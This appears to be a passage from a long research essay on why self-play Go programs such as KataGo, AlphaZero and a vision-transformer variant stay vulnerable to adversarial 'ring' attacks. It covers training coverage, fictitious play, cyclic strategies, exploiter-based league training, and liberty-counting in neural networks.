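The search limits shared errors. If a capture is only two or three moves away, a few visits will probably find it, and the program will play it whatever the value network first estimated. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found and fixed most easy exploits. The remaining errors should mostly be ones where the reward comes late and the moves leading to it look poor, as in the ring attack.

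A recent training method shows both the strength and the limits of learning from one's own results. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart self-play from positions where the program's estimates disagreed with the outcome. They call the disagreement regret. For position $s_t$ in a game that ends at move $T$ with result $z$, it is

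$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}(V_i - z)^2$$

where $V_i$ is the search's value for the move it chose at step $i$. They continued training a strong program for 9-by-9 Go in this way, and its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary self-play from the same starting network brought no improvement, and neither did restarting from earlier positions picked at random.

But if both sides wrongly treat a ring as safe, the estimate stays around +0.98, the ring's owner wins, and the regret is about $0.02^2$, or 0.0004. If the other side had captured the ring, the same estimate would have produced a regret of nearly 4. The method finds mistakes that self-play has already exposed, so its formula implies that it will overlook mistakes that both players share.

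### Positions the program reaches and positions an opponent can reach

Let $\pi$ stand for the program's way of choosing moves. In self-play, $\pi$ chooses for both sides, and some positions come up much more often than others. If $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ appears and $e(s)$ is the network's error there, training works to reduce the average

$$\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

A huge error costs almost nothing in this average if $d(s)$ is close to zero.

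An outside opponent replaces $\pi$ on only one side of the board. The opponent can play any legal move, including moves that $\pi$ would never make, and so can lead the game into any position that the program's own replies allow, however rare that position is in self-play. An opponent who knows where $e(s)$ is large can aim for those positions. Idealized forms of self-play provably end in play that no opponent can exploit, but nothing in the sum above guarantees that a real training run will get there.

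Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) came close to measuring this gap in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, which is a solved game, so a perfect solver can grade every move. In 60 games against itself, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. In positions reached by random legal moves, it did so only 58.9% of the time.

The second figure rests on only 56 positions, and random play may produce harder ones. The solver also prefers quick wins to slow ones, so some of the mismatches probably did not change who would win. The program was unreliable even in its own games, where its first mistake usually came within the first two or three moves. Still, the drop is large and in the expected direction. Kong and colleagues found smaller drops in Chomp, a game of taking bites from a grid with one poisoned square. The figure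 fell from 60.9% to 50% on one board and from 47.4% to 40% on another, with about 35 random positions each.

Trudeau and Bowling studied which positions self-play visits. AlphaZero varies its moves at random only near the start of a game. When they plotted the number of different positions it reached at each move of Connect Four, the slope of the curve dropped abruptly at move 10, where that randomness stopped. The number then declined gradually as more games ended. In 9-by-9 Go, the number stayed fairly level. They then built Go-Exploit, which starts many self-play games from positions it has saved earlier. It reached more different positions late in the game, and its value network predicted results better. The average squared error on positions from 9-by-9 Go games was between 0.214 and 0.241 for the four versions of Go-Exploit, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero.

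Those test games all started from the empty board, where AlphaZero had started all its training games and Go-Exploit only some. Go-Exploit's advantage may come from training on more varied positions, but its games were also shorter because many started partway through. It finished about twice as many games per training step and so had about twice as many independent results to learn from. The experiment can't separate the effect of the variety from that of the extra results.

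*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted the positions that arose during self-play in Connect Four and Pentago, another board game, and found that their frequencies follow a power law, in which a few positions recur constantly and a huge number hardly ever appear. Opening moves in human chess and Go follow a similar pattern, though, so the large number of rare positions can't by itself explain a mistake that humans don't make.

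### Why random exploration rarely adds up to a plan

The designers of these programs knew that self-play could become too narrow, and they built in several ways of trying unlikely moves. The oldest is noise at the root. During training, AlphaZero and KataGo replace a quarter of the policy network's probability there with random numbers:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,P_{\text{network}}(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

On an empty 19-by-19 board, the noise $\eta$ behaves roughly as if the program picked eleven legal moves at random and gave each an extra 2.5%. Any particular move has about a 3% chance of being picked.

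An extra 2.5% is enough to get a move its first visit, but Wu found that a good move could look bad on its first evaluation and then not be searched further. KataGo therefore ensures that any root move that has been visited once gets at least $\sqrt{2PN}$ visits. With $P$ at 2.5% and $N$ at 800 visits, that is about six.

Most moves that the noise picks out are bad, and Wu didn't want the policy network to learn to recommend them. After the search, KataGo subtracts the extra visits unless the move turned out well enough to justify them, and discards any move left with a single visit. Wu calls this policy target pruning. A short training run without forced visits and pruning needed about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength, so the two techniques are useful for ordinary play.

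Noise and forced visits help much less with a long plan. Six visits can reveal a surprise a few moves away, but they are unlikely to reach a capture thirty moves later. If the move still looks 0.5 worse after those six visits, Wu's formulas reduce its count to one visit and then to none, so its training target is zero again. KataGo also chooses the move it plays from the pruned counts, so it doesn't play this one either. On three quarters of its turns, KataGo runs only a quick search without noise or forced visits.

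Single odd moves rarely add up to a plan. Suppose an attack needs $k$ moves that the network rates as bad, and the program plays a suitable one with probability $q$ each time. The chance of playing them all is $q^k$. If $q$ is 1%, a three-move plan appears once in a million attempts, and a five-move plan once in ten billion. With one attempt per game in the 57 million games of KataGo's training, the three-move plan would appear about 57 times and the five-move plan almost certainly never.

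This calculation treats the moves as independent, but the first few may make the next one look natural. A real game also offers many chances to start the plan, and several different moves may serve it equally well. If ten moves would do at each step, $q$ rises to about 10%, and the five-move plan appears about 570 times. In the game Pelrine analysed, White spent more than a hundred moves building the outer wall, but many of them may have been moves the network would ordinarily play. Nobody has measured how many of the moves in a ring attack KataGo would not have played, and the result depends heavily on that number.

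Wu also varied KataGo's self-play games, partly to give the program experience of positions that strong players would never reach. KataGo draws roughly the first 14 moves of a full-size game from the policy network, without search. In 5% of games, it plays an early move chosen as the best of three to ten random candidates. At 2.5% of positions, it creates a side branch with an alternative move and records the reply that a full search finds.

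The side branches seem well suited to teaching refutations, but they are short. Only a quarter continue for another move, and a quarter of those for one more. The program doesn't play them out to a result, so the value network's label comes from the search's estimate of who is winning. If the search misjudges a ring, the label is wrong too. When Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's varied openings and branches to a plain AlphaZero program for Connect Four, learning sped up only slightly.

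Later versions of KataGo added further measures, which the documentation describes:

- The program now aims half of its noise at moves that have a low probability but still stand out from the hopeless ones. Moves in known blind spots usually do, and pruning helps here by clearing away the haze of probability that would otherwise hide them. The developers haven't tested this change in a controlled run.
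- It flattens the root probabilities slightly before each search, so that a move as good as the favourite doesn't fade away for no reason. This is little help to a move that the search wrongly considers worse.
- It trains more heavily on positions where the search's choice surprised the policy network. A rare discovery then spreads faster, but the search has to make the discovery first.

The most direct remedy is to start some games from the neglected positions. KataGo's developers began doing this for rings in December 2022, after they had learned from the attacks which positions to use.

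### How little a rare flaw costs

Suppose a flaw comes up in one game out of 10,000 and turns a certain win into a coin flip. It lowers the win rate by half a game in 10,000, or 0.005 percentage points. Between players of equal strength, one Elo point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so the flaw lowers the rating by roughly 0.035 points.

No ordinary test can detect a difference that small. When Wu played KataGo against ELF OpenGo for 400 games, KataGo won 239, a lead of 69 Elo points with a margin of error of 36. That margin of error is about a thousand times the rating KataGo loses to the flaw. In the same training run, each new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one to replace it in self-play, and luck alone typically moves such a result by 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.005 percentage points would take about 400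 million games, seven times as many as KataGo played in all of its training.

Even the 0.035 Elo figure is based on an opponent who exploits the flaw whenever it comes up. If two successive KataGo networks both overlook the danger to a ring, neither will exploit the other's mistake, so the flaw won't affect the results of their test games. The ring-capturing adversary steers every game towards such a position, and KataGo loses to it nearly every time.

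Still, the small drop in win rate can't fully explain why the program fails to learn. Training adjusts the network after individual positions, not after matches, and a confident estimate that turns out wrong produces a large correction. One game in 10,000 would still be 5,700 games out of 57 million, and if the attacker had captured the ring in a good share of them, the network might well have learned to watch for it. The small drop explains why the people running the training noticed nothing wrong. The shared error matters more to the network's failure to learn, because even when a vulnerable ring appears in self-play, the game can end without either player trying to capture it.

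## Why does holding your own against yourself not make you hard to beat?

Two copies of the same player break even on average, whether the player is a beginner or a champion. Self-play training relies on the stronger idea that a program which keeps improving against its recent self will eventually become hard for anyone to beat. Game theorists have proved results of this kind since 1951, and Wang and colleagues mention them as a reason one might have expected self-play programs to be robust. But the proofs describe a procedure that differs from KataGo's training in several ways.

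### Measuring the worst case

Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average result of player $\sigma$ against player $\pi$. In a game that treats both sides alike, $u(\pi,\pi)=0$ for every player. Go isn't quite like that because Black moves first, but it becomes so if the players meet twice and swap colours. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the result that the best possible opponent gets against it:

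$$E(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi)$$

This is never below zero, since an opponent can always copy $\pi$. It equals zero only for a player that nobody can beat on average. Two such players form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

If a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25. Always throwing rock averages 0, and always throwing scissors averages −0.25. No mix of the three does better than always throwing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Someone who throws only rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and someone who throws each a third of the time has 0. All three players average 0 against themselves.

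Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in Go, because that would require searching through all possible opponents. Researchers have done it for a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go is vastly larger. However, any actual opponent's average result gives a lower bound. Without draws, a win rate of $w$ means an average result of $2w-1$. The ring-capturing adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95. By this measure, KataGo is almost as exploitable as someone who always plays rock, although the winning reply to KataGo is far harder to find.

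### What fictitious play guarantees

The classic guarantee concerns fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949 as a way for a computer to find equilibria. Two players meet again and again. In every round, each player looks at everything the other has played so far and chooses the best reply to that average. If $\bar\pi_t$ is a player's average strategy after $t$ rounds and $b_{t+1}$ is that player's next choice, the new average is

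$$\bar\pi_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar\pi_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,b_{t+1}$$

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play works in two-player zero-sum games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, and exploitability approaches zero. This can fail in games that aren't zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found one in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never settles down.

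In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with rock soon switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and they never stop cycling. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a version in which each run of the same throw is one round longer than the run before it. Each throw's share of all rounds still approaches a third. But at any moment each player is repeating a single throw, and an opponent who knew which throw it was could win every round. Robinson's result applies to the average over all rounds, and the most recent strategy can stay as exploitable as ever.

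Convergence can also be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that every two-player zero-sum game converges at least this fast. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game that has ten moves per player, where exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues then proved there is no limit to how slow convergence can get. In one of their games, which has 76 moves per player, exploitability falls as $t^{-1/8}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

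These games are designed to converge slowly, and many others converge faster. But they are also tiny compared with board games. When game theorists put a board game into this form, each "move" is a complete plan for every position that could come up, and even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ such plans.

*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapts fictitious play to games with many turns, so that a program can improve position by position without listing whole plans. The replies don't have to be exact, but their errors must shrink towards zero during training. Each new reply must also count for less and less in the average, though not so much less that learning stops. The version with the full guarantee works through every position in every round. A second version learns from sampled games, using machine learning both to find the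 replies and to imitate the average. It got close to an equilibrium in small poker games.

### What practical self-play leaves out

KataGo's training doesn't compute exact best replies, because its search models the opponent as responding the way the network itself would. An exact best reply to KataGo's 2022 network would have beaten it at least as often as the adversary did, whereas in Wu's main run a new network could replace the old one after winning just half of its test games. With exact best replies, self-play would have produced the ring attack, or something even more effective, in the next round.

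KataGo also uses its current network for both sides of each training game, rather than playing against an average of its past selves. Its training data mix games from many recent networks, which smooths training a little. The program people download is a recent network too, not an average over the whole run.

KataGo's self-play games don't cover every position, and an error that both sides share can keep KataGo from learning even from positions that do come up.

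The missing average may be the least serious gap in Go. Both players see the whole board, so there is a best way to play that needs no bluffing or randomness. If a program kept visiting every position and corrected its errors exactly, it would first get the final moves right, then the positions just before them, and so on back to the empty board, without needing an average. Go has far too many positions for that, so the poor coverage and inexact replies are probably more serious.

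### Progress that goes in circles

In other games, self-play can fail even if it finds an exact best reply every time. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) describes self-play as a loop that trains each new agent to beat the previous one. This assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor will at least not lose to earlier ones. The assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the loop replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Each new agent wins every game against the last one, which looks like progress, but after 300 rounds the program is playing rock again.

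Learning in small steps doesn't avoid this. In a game that Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game, each agent is a point inside a circle, and the result of $v=(v_1,v_2)$ against $w=(w_1,w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$$

The centre ties with everyone, so it has zero exploitability. The further an agent is from the centre, the more the right opponent can win against it. When an agent at $w$ trains against its current self, it improves fastest in the direction $(w_2,-w_1)$, at right angles to the line from the centre. Adding $\eta(w_2,-w_1)$ to $w$ gives a new agent that beats the old one by $\eta|w|^2$ but is slightly further from the centre, at a distance of $|w|\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. Repeating this makes the agent circle the centre and drift outwards, so it becomes slightly more exploitable each time it beats its previous version.

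Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that any game of this type is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and results depend only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents. Self-play suits the transitive part, so how well it does in a real game depends on how large the cyclic part is among the agents that training produces.

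### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes a serious argument that cycles should pose little danger to strong Go programs. For a game to be worth playing, people need to feel that practice helps them beat less experienced players, so the game must have a large transitive part. They also like a variety of styles that counter one another, so it must have cycles too. But a strong player has learned to handle all the common styles, so results at the highest level should depend mostly on skill. If height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles, the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrowing to a point at the top. It also narrows toward the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

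Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has this wide middle, with a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, each player first fills one half of the board in an order that spells out an identification number. Both players then look up who is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. No human plays like this, so the proof is no reason to expect such cycles among good players.

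The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments. For most of the nine games it tested, the team sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mainly by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. It sorted these agents into layers of skill and found the most cycles at middling strength and far fewer near the top. It also simulated learning with a group of agents, repeatedly replacing the oldest agent with one that beat the group on average. Small groups got stuck in cycles, but groups above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest agents.

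This would explain why plain self-play was enough for AlphaZero. Tree search starts the program at a high level of skill, where there are few styles of play left to cover, so improving against itself should also make it stronger against other opponents.

The ring attack is hard to fit into this picture. KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet it loses to an adversary that a novice beats. Czarnecki and colleagues sort agents into layers by finding the equilibrium mixture of all of them, calling the agents in that mixture the top layer, and repeating this with the rest. If the novice always loses to KataGo and always beats the adversary, the equilibrium mixture of the three is about 34% KataGo, 34% the adversary and 32% the novice, so this method puts all three in the top layer.

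The novice is clearly not a top Go player. Adding a good club player would displace the novice, and a program that matched KataGo but defended its ring-shaped groups would lose to none of them. A perfect player loses to no one, so the shape must eventually narrow to a point. The Go results show that a program can beat every human and still be far from perfect play.

The sampling probably explains why the experiments missed this. The Go agents played on a 3-by-3 board, and nobody had trained any of them to beat a particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that looks weaker than another may belong to a cycle whose other members haven't been found yet. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and they suggest that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms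 than for people.

Among agents that are all trying to play well, results do seem to become mostly transitive. Later KataGo networks usually beat earlier ones, and ratings predict their results well. But these ratings come from a small group of similar players, so a very different opponent could still beat a highly rated network.

Even the narrower version may not hold for every board game. *JiangJun* (2023) compared successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi (Chinese chess). After about 115,000 training steps, the equilibrium was spread almost evenly over the versions, so the latest one didn't dominate. The versions may still have been beating one another in cycles, or training may have stalled and left them about equally strong. With JiangJun's own method, which trains against a population of agents, the latest version did dominate.

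### A second team attacks AlphaZero

The evidence against self-play in Go also includes attacks on AlphaZero. At around the same time as the KataGo work, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked DeepMind's in-house copies of AlphaZero, also by training an attacker against a frozen victim. They first checked the method in small games where exploitability can be computed exactly, and the method usually found at least 95% of the exact value.

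Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero on Go that differed in how the value network learned. The weaker version won only 23.25% of the games between them, but the attacker beat it in about 20% of games, compared with about 40% against the stronger version. They conclude that choosing a program by head-to-head results can mean choosing the more exploitable one.

That conclusion is tentative, because a copy of either program would win 50% of its games against the original, so an attacker that wins 20% or 40% hasn't shown that either program has a weakness to exploit. The win rates only measure how well this attacker did after a fixed amount of training, and a better attacker might get different results against the two programs.

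The same paper does report a better attacker, trained first against AlphaZero with one visit per move, then 10, 50 and so on up to 800. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The second figure implies an exploitability of at least 0.3. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. The published article gives win rates but doesn't describe the games, so we can't tell whether the attacker captured rings. Still, another team found a large weakness in another self-play program, and the result shows that an attacker's failure may only mean that its training was too short or badly arranged.

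### Training with exploiters

DeepMind had already met this problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar program, describes the game as full of strategies that counter one another in cycles. A program that trains only against the latest version of itself can forget how to beat an old strategy while learning to beat a new one.

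AlphaStar therefore trained in what DeepMind called a league. The main agents, which were meant to become strong all-round players, faced current and past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that were hardest for them to beat. Other agents, called main exploiters, played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The training procedure periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier state so that they would find new strategies instead of refining old ones.

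DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise against one particular strategy. Such a friend doesn't need to be good against anyone else. A main exploiter has much the same job as the adversary that captures KataGo's rings, except that the main agent can learn from its losses. In principle, this training fills some of the gaps in plain self-play, because the exploiters look for something closer to a best reply and the old opponents stay in the pool. AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players, though researchers later found that some uncommon counter-strategies still worked against it.

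A more general family of methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing population of agents. Each round, it computes the equilibrium mixture of the population, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, and adds the agent to the population. Balduzzi and colleagues tested three versions in two games about dividing resources between contests, where strategic cycles are very common. All three clearly beat the final agent from plain self-play. But when self-play's earlier agents were also kept as a population, that population slightly outperformed two of the three PSRO versions in one of the games. Much of PSRO's benefit in that game may have come from keeping old agents.

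Recent experiments give conflicting evidence about how much of this machinery is necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in an online war game without training against a population of opponents. The agent held first place on the public one-on-one ladder during a two-month trial and beat the strongest humans and earlier programs. The ladder was a better test than games against itself because it gave many people a chance to look for weaknesses. But people had used KataGo for years before anyone noticed its trouble with rings, and the paper's conclusion is based on games against existing players, not against an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

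*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against trained attackers. The attackers won about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of self-play, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. Self-play probably did make Solly less exploitable. But some of the drop could be due to the attackers' limits, because a better player's mistakes are harder to find and the attackers used a fairly simple learning method.

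*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents trained by several methods and trained an attacker against each one until the attacker stopped improving. Agents from two-player methods, including league training and PSRO, were mostly harder to exploit than one that had learned without an opponent, but the attackers still ended up winning more than half their games against every one of them.

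## Is the cause rare data or the design of the network?

The rarity of rings in self-play can't by itself explain why KataGo misplays them. After the opening, nearly every position in a game of Go is new to KataGo, yet it plays most of them better than any human, because what it learns from common shapes usually carries over to uncommon ones. Something must prevent what it learns in ordinary fights from carrying over to fights that involve a ring.

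David Wu, KataGo's author, wrote in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* in 2023 that he suspected KataGo counts liberties by a method that fails only on groups that close into a large ring. He thinks KataGo's kind of neural network learns this method naturally, and that rings were too rare in the training data to force it to learn a better one.

### Counting liberties with running totals

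KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional. A convolutional network stores a set of numbers for every point of the board and recalculates them in a series of layers. In each layer, the new numbers at a point depend only on the old numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information from further away travels one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of two such layers, so information could travel about 80 points. Some of KataGo's layers also send board-wide averages and maximums to every point, but these don't indicate which stones are connected.

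A group's liberties can lie anywhere along it, so the network has to add them up in local steps. Wu suggests it keeps running totals. Each layer moves the totals one stone further along the group and adds the liberties next to that stone. The network keeps a separate total for each direction, so a total never goes straight back the way it came.

In one example, a black stone has three others attached to it, on the left, on the right and below. White has filled most of the points around them and left five liberties, two next to the left stone and one next to each of the others. In the first step, the three outer stones pass 2, 1 and 1 to the middle stone, which adds its own 1 and gets 5. In the second step, the middle stone passes each outer stone the total minus what that stone contributed. The left stone receives 3 and adds its own 2, and the right and bottom stones each receive 4 and add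 1. All four stones now have the correct total. Further steps don't change it, because the outer stones have no other neighbours to pass counts to. The same method works on any branching chain, however long, if there are enough steps for the counts to get from one end to the other.

In a ring of 20 black stones with four liberties in all, a stone with no liberties of its own receives totals from both sides. After ten steps, totals have reached it from halfway round the ring in each direction, and the count is right or nearly right, since only the stone directly opposite has contributed twice. But the totals keep moving, and after 20 steps each has gone all the way round, so the stone gets 4 from each side, or 8. After 40 steps it gets 16. If a white stone replaced one of the black stones that has no liberties, the ring would become a horseshoe, the totals would stop at its two ends, and the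 count would be 4 again.

This error matters in a capturing race. A ring with four liberties has already lost to an inner group with five, but if the network counts the four as eight, Black still seems well ahead and free to play elsewhere.

A real network works with approximate values, and it doesn't have to use every layer for counting. If it stopped after ten steps, it would get the 20-stone ring about right. But a winding chain of 30 stones may need 29 steps, and long chains like this come up far more often than large rings.

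To count correctly on a ring, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu compares this to a common programming mistake. A routine that follows links works on branching structures but can go round a loop forever unless it keeps a list of the places it has visited. Leaving out the list makes the program shorter and saves memory. Similarly, keeping track of counted stones would use network capacity that could improve play in ordinary positions, so training is unlikely to produce this tracking if large rings hardly ever decide a game.

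The theory also has to account for small rings, which surround many eyes. KataGo has no trouble with the smallest, which consists of eight stones around a single empty point. Wu points out that a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape. It fits exactly into the 3-by-3 patch that a single layer covers. Small rings also appear constantly in the training data, and the network has to recognize them to tell whether a group has two eyes. It can learn them as shapes, without relying on running totals.

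### What happens when the ring is broken

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether this is the whole story, because KataGo fails here but solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring is present.

He had also edited positions in which the adversary fooled KataGo. In the edited versions, the inner group was still completely surrounded, but the stones around it no longer formed a closed ring. He broke the ring with a crosscut, in which two black and two white stones fill a two-by-two square, each pair on a diagonal. Diagonal contact doesn't connect stones, so the crosscut breaks the black ring without letting the white stones inside escape. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a closed ring and correctly judged those with a broken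 ring, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

This rules out simpler explanations, such as that KataGo overlooks surrounded groups in general or can't handle a race between an inner and an outer group. But the comparison doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Breaking a ring also turns it into a much more common shape, so a network that had learned too little about rings would improve in the same way. Wu said he had not directly confirmed the counting method, which would require examining the network's internal activations.

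Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he sees a notable case only every few years, and it usually makes the Go news. He is going by his impression of human games, not a count of KataGo's. Even 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games would be 57,000, plenty for a human learner. The true number may be far smaller, and someone could count them because KataGo's training games are public.

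Wu also has indirect evidence from KataGo's later training. When a few tenths of a percent of its games began from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. He infers that rings had been much rarer than that in earlier training. The inference is reasonable, but the network probably learns more from a game that starts with a ring on the board than from one where a ring happens to form and nobody attacks it. KataGo's network was still convolutional, so the change also shows that a convolutional network can learn to evaluate at least some rings better.

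Wu thought there was a more than 70% chance that his general account was right, even if some details were wrong. That account includes both the convolutional network and the rare data as causes, so he wasn't choosing between them. He thought it "could go either way" whether a transformer, a different type of network, would have less trouble with rings, and nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

Comparing KataGo with other programs doesn't settle which cause matters more either. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also misjudge rings, so the weakness can't be an accident of KataGo's training. But they all combine a convolutional network with self-play, and large rings are presumably rare in all their games. To separate the two causes, someone had to change one and keep the other the same.

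### A Go program without convolution

The team behind the attacks first tried a small change to the design. They trained convolutional networks whose layers took in a wider patch of the board, but the problem with rings didn't improve. However, these networks were trained on KataGo's old self-play games, so they may have learned the error from those games.

Tseng and colleagues then replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for recognizing images. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. In every layer, each patch can draw information directly from any other patch, and the network learns which ones to use. Two stones on opposite sides of a ring can therefore affect each other's numbers within a single layer.

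The new program learned only from games it played against itself. The team started with a network of four layers, moved to eight, and finished with 16. Each larger network first trained on games the smaller ones had played, then generated its own. Training took 563 V100-days, a small fraction of what KataGo used. KataGo starts some of its training games from unusual positions chosen by hand, but the team left these out.

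The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional program and was weaker for the same amount of computation, but with enough search it became very strong. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the human record of 3,877, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. These ratings come from games against KataGo networks, so the team also arranged games against professionals. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

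The transformer lost to Li after misplaying the flying dagger, the same long corner sequence that Shin Jinseo later used in Seoul. Early versions of KataGo also had trouble with it, until the developers added positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer seems to have developed this old KataGo weakness as well as the one with rings, which suggests that the two kinds of network learn similar things from self-play.

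Without any training against the transformer, the original ring-capturing adversary won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits per move, close to the 3.5% it had won against ELF OpenGo. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 V100-days, after which it won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary's training had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer's. The evidence that it was exploiting a weakness therefore comes from its games, not from a comparison of total computation.

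In one game on the project's *Vision transformer* page, the adversary had built its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. A few moves later the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally have ended the danger. The adversary then built a second group in the empty space and captured the whole ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He found this the easiest of the attacks he tried against the programs in the study.

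For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in almost the same way, and it ended up about as strong as the eight-layer transformer. The adversary that had learned to beat the transformer also beat this network easily, so its attack didn't depend on anything specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and neither showed any sign of recovering as it got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a slightly lower playing strength than the transformer.

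The transformer lost to the attack even on a 13-by-13 board, which is evidence against the objection that its 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring that spans the board. If that were the problem, smaller boards should help, because there is less to keep track of. The team also found a ring on an 11-by-11 board that the transformer misjudged. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers changed one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

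This repeats Wu's broken-ring comparison in a network that isn't convolutional, with the same result. The team tested only one position, which they built by hand, and more search corrected the error, lowering White's estimated chance to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. Still, a difference of nearly 80 percentage points from a single stone is hard to explain unless the closed ring itself is the problem.

### What the transformer result rules out

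Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, and they regard self-play as a likely remaining candidate. *Vision transformer* describes the result as ruling out convolution as the root cause.

The experiment shows that a program can have this blind spot without a convolutional network. This counts against any theory that rings are impossible to recognize because of the local layers. Convolution may still play a part in KataGo's case, since two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons, or one design can make the mistake more likely without being necessary for it.

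The two networks may also have learned the same shortcut. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but to count a group's liberties it still has to work out which stones belong to the group. It could do this by following the connections from stone to stone and adding up liberties on the way. It could then double-count on a ring, just as a convolutional network would. This method is simple and gives the right answer in nearly every game, so training would do little to change it in either network. Nobody has shown that the transformer does this, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

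It also doesn't follow that self-play is to blame. Besides self-play, the transformer shared KataGo's inputs, output layers and general method of training, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its average error. Its training data presumably contained few rings, since it played the same game, but rings could be rare for reasons unrelated to self-play. Elsewhere in the paper, Tseng and colleagues say more cautiously that the shared weakness may come from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it.

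This transformer may not have been very good for Go, either, since it was weaker than convolutional networks for the same amount of computation. According to KataGo's training site, the version released in July 2026 was the first official one to support transformers, and these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Better transformers might also judge rings better, though KataGo's earlier gains in strength did not improve its judgement of rings.

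Wu has since put more weight on how little the program's general knowledge of fighting carries over to races with a ring. In a capturing race, the groups may have a large eye, a small one or none, they may share liberties, and either may be in a second race with another group. Ordinary self-play covers this variety fairly well. Races with a ring can have nearly all the same complications, but Wu thinks the program doesn't apply enough of what it has learned from other races to them. It has to relearn many of the cases from very few examples.

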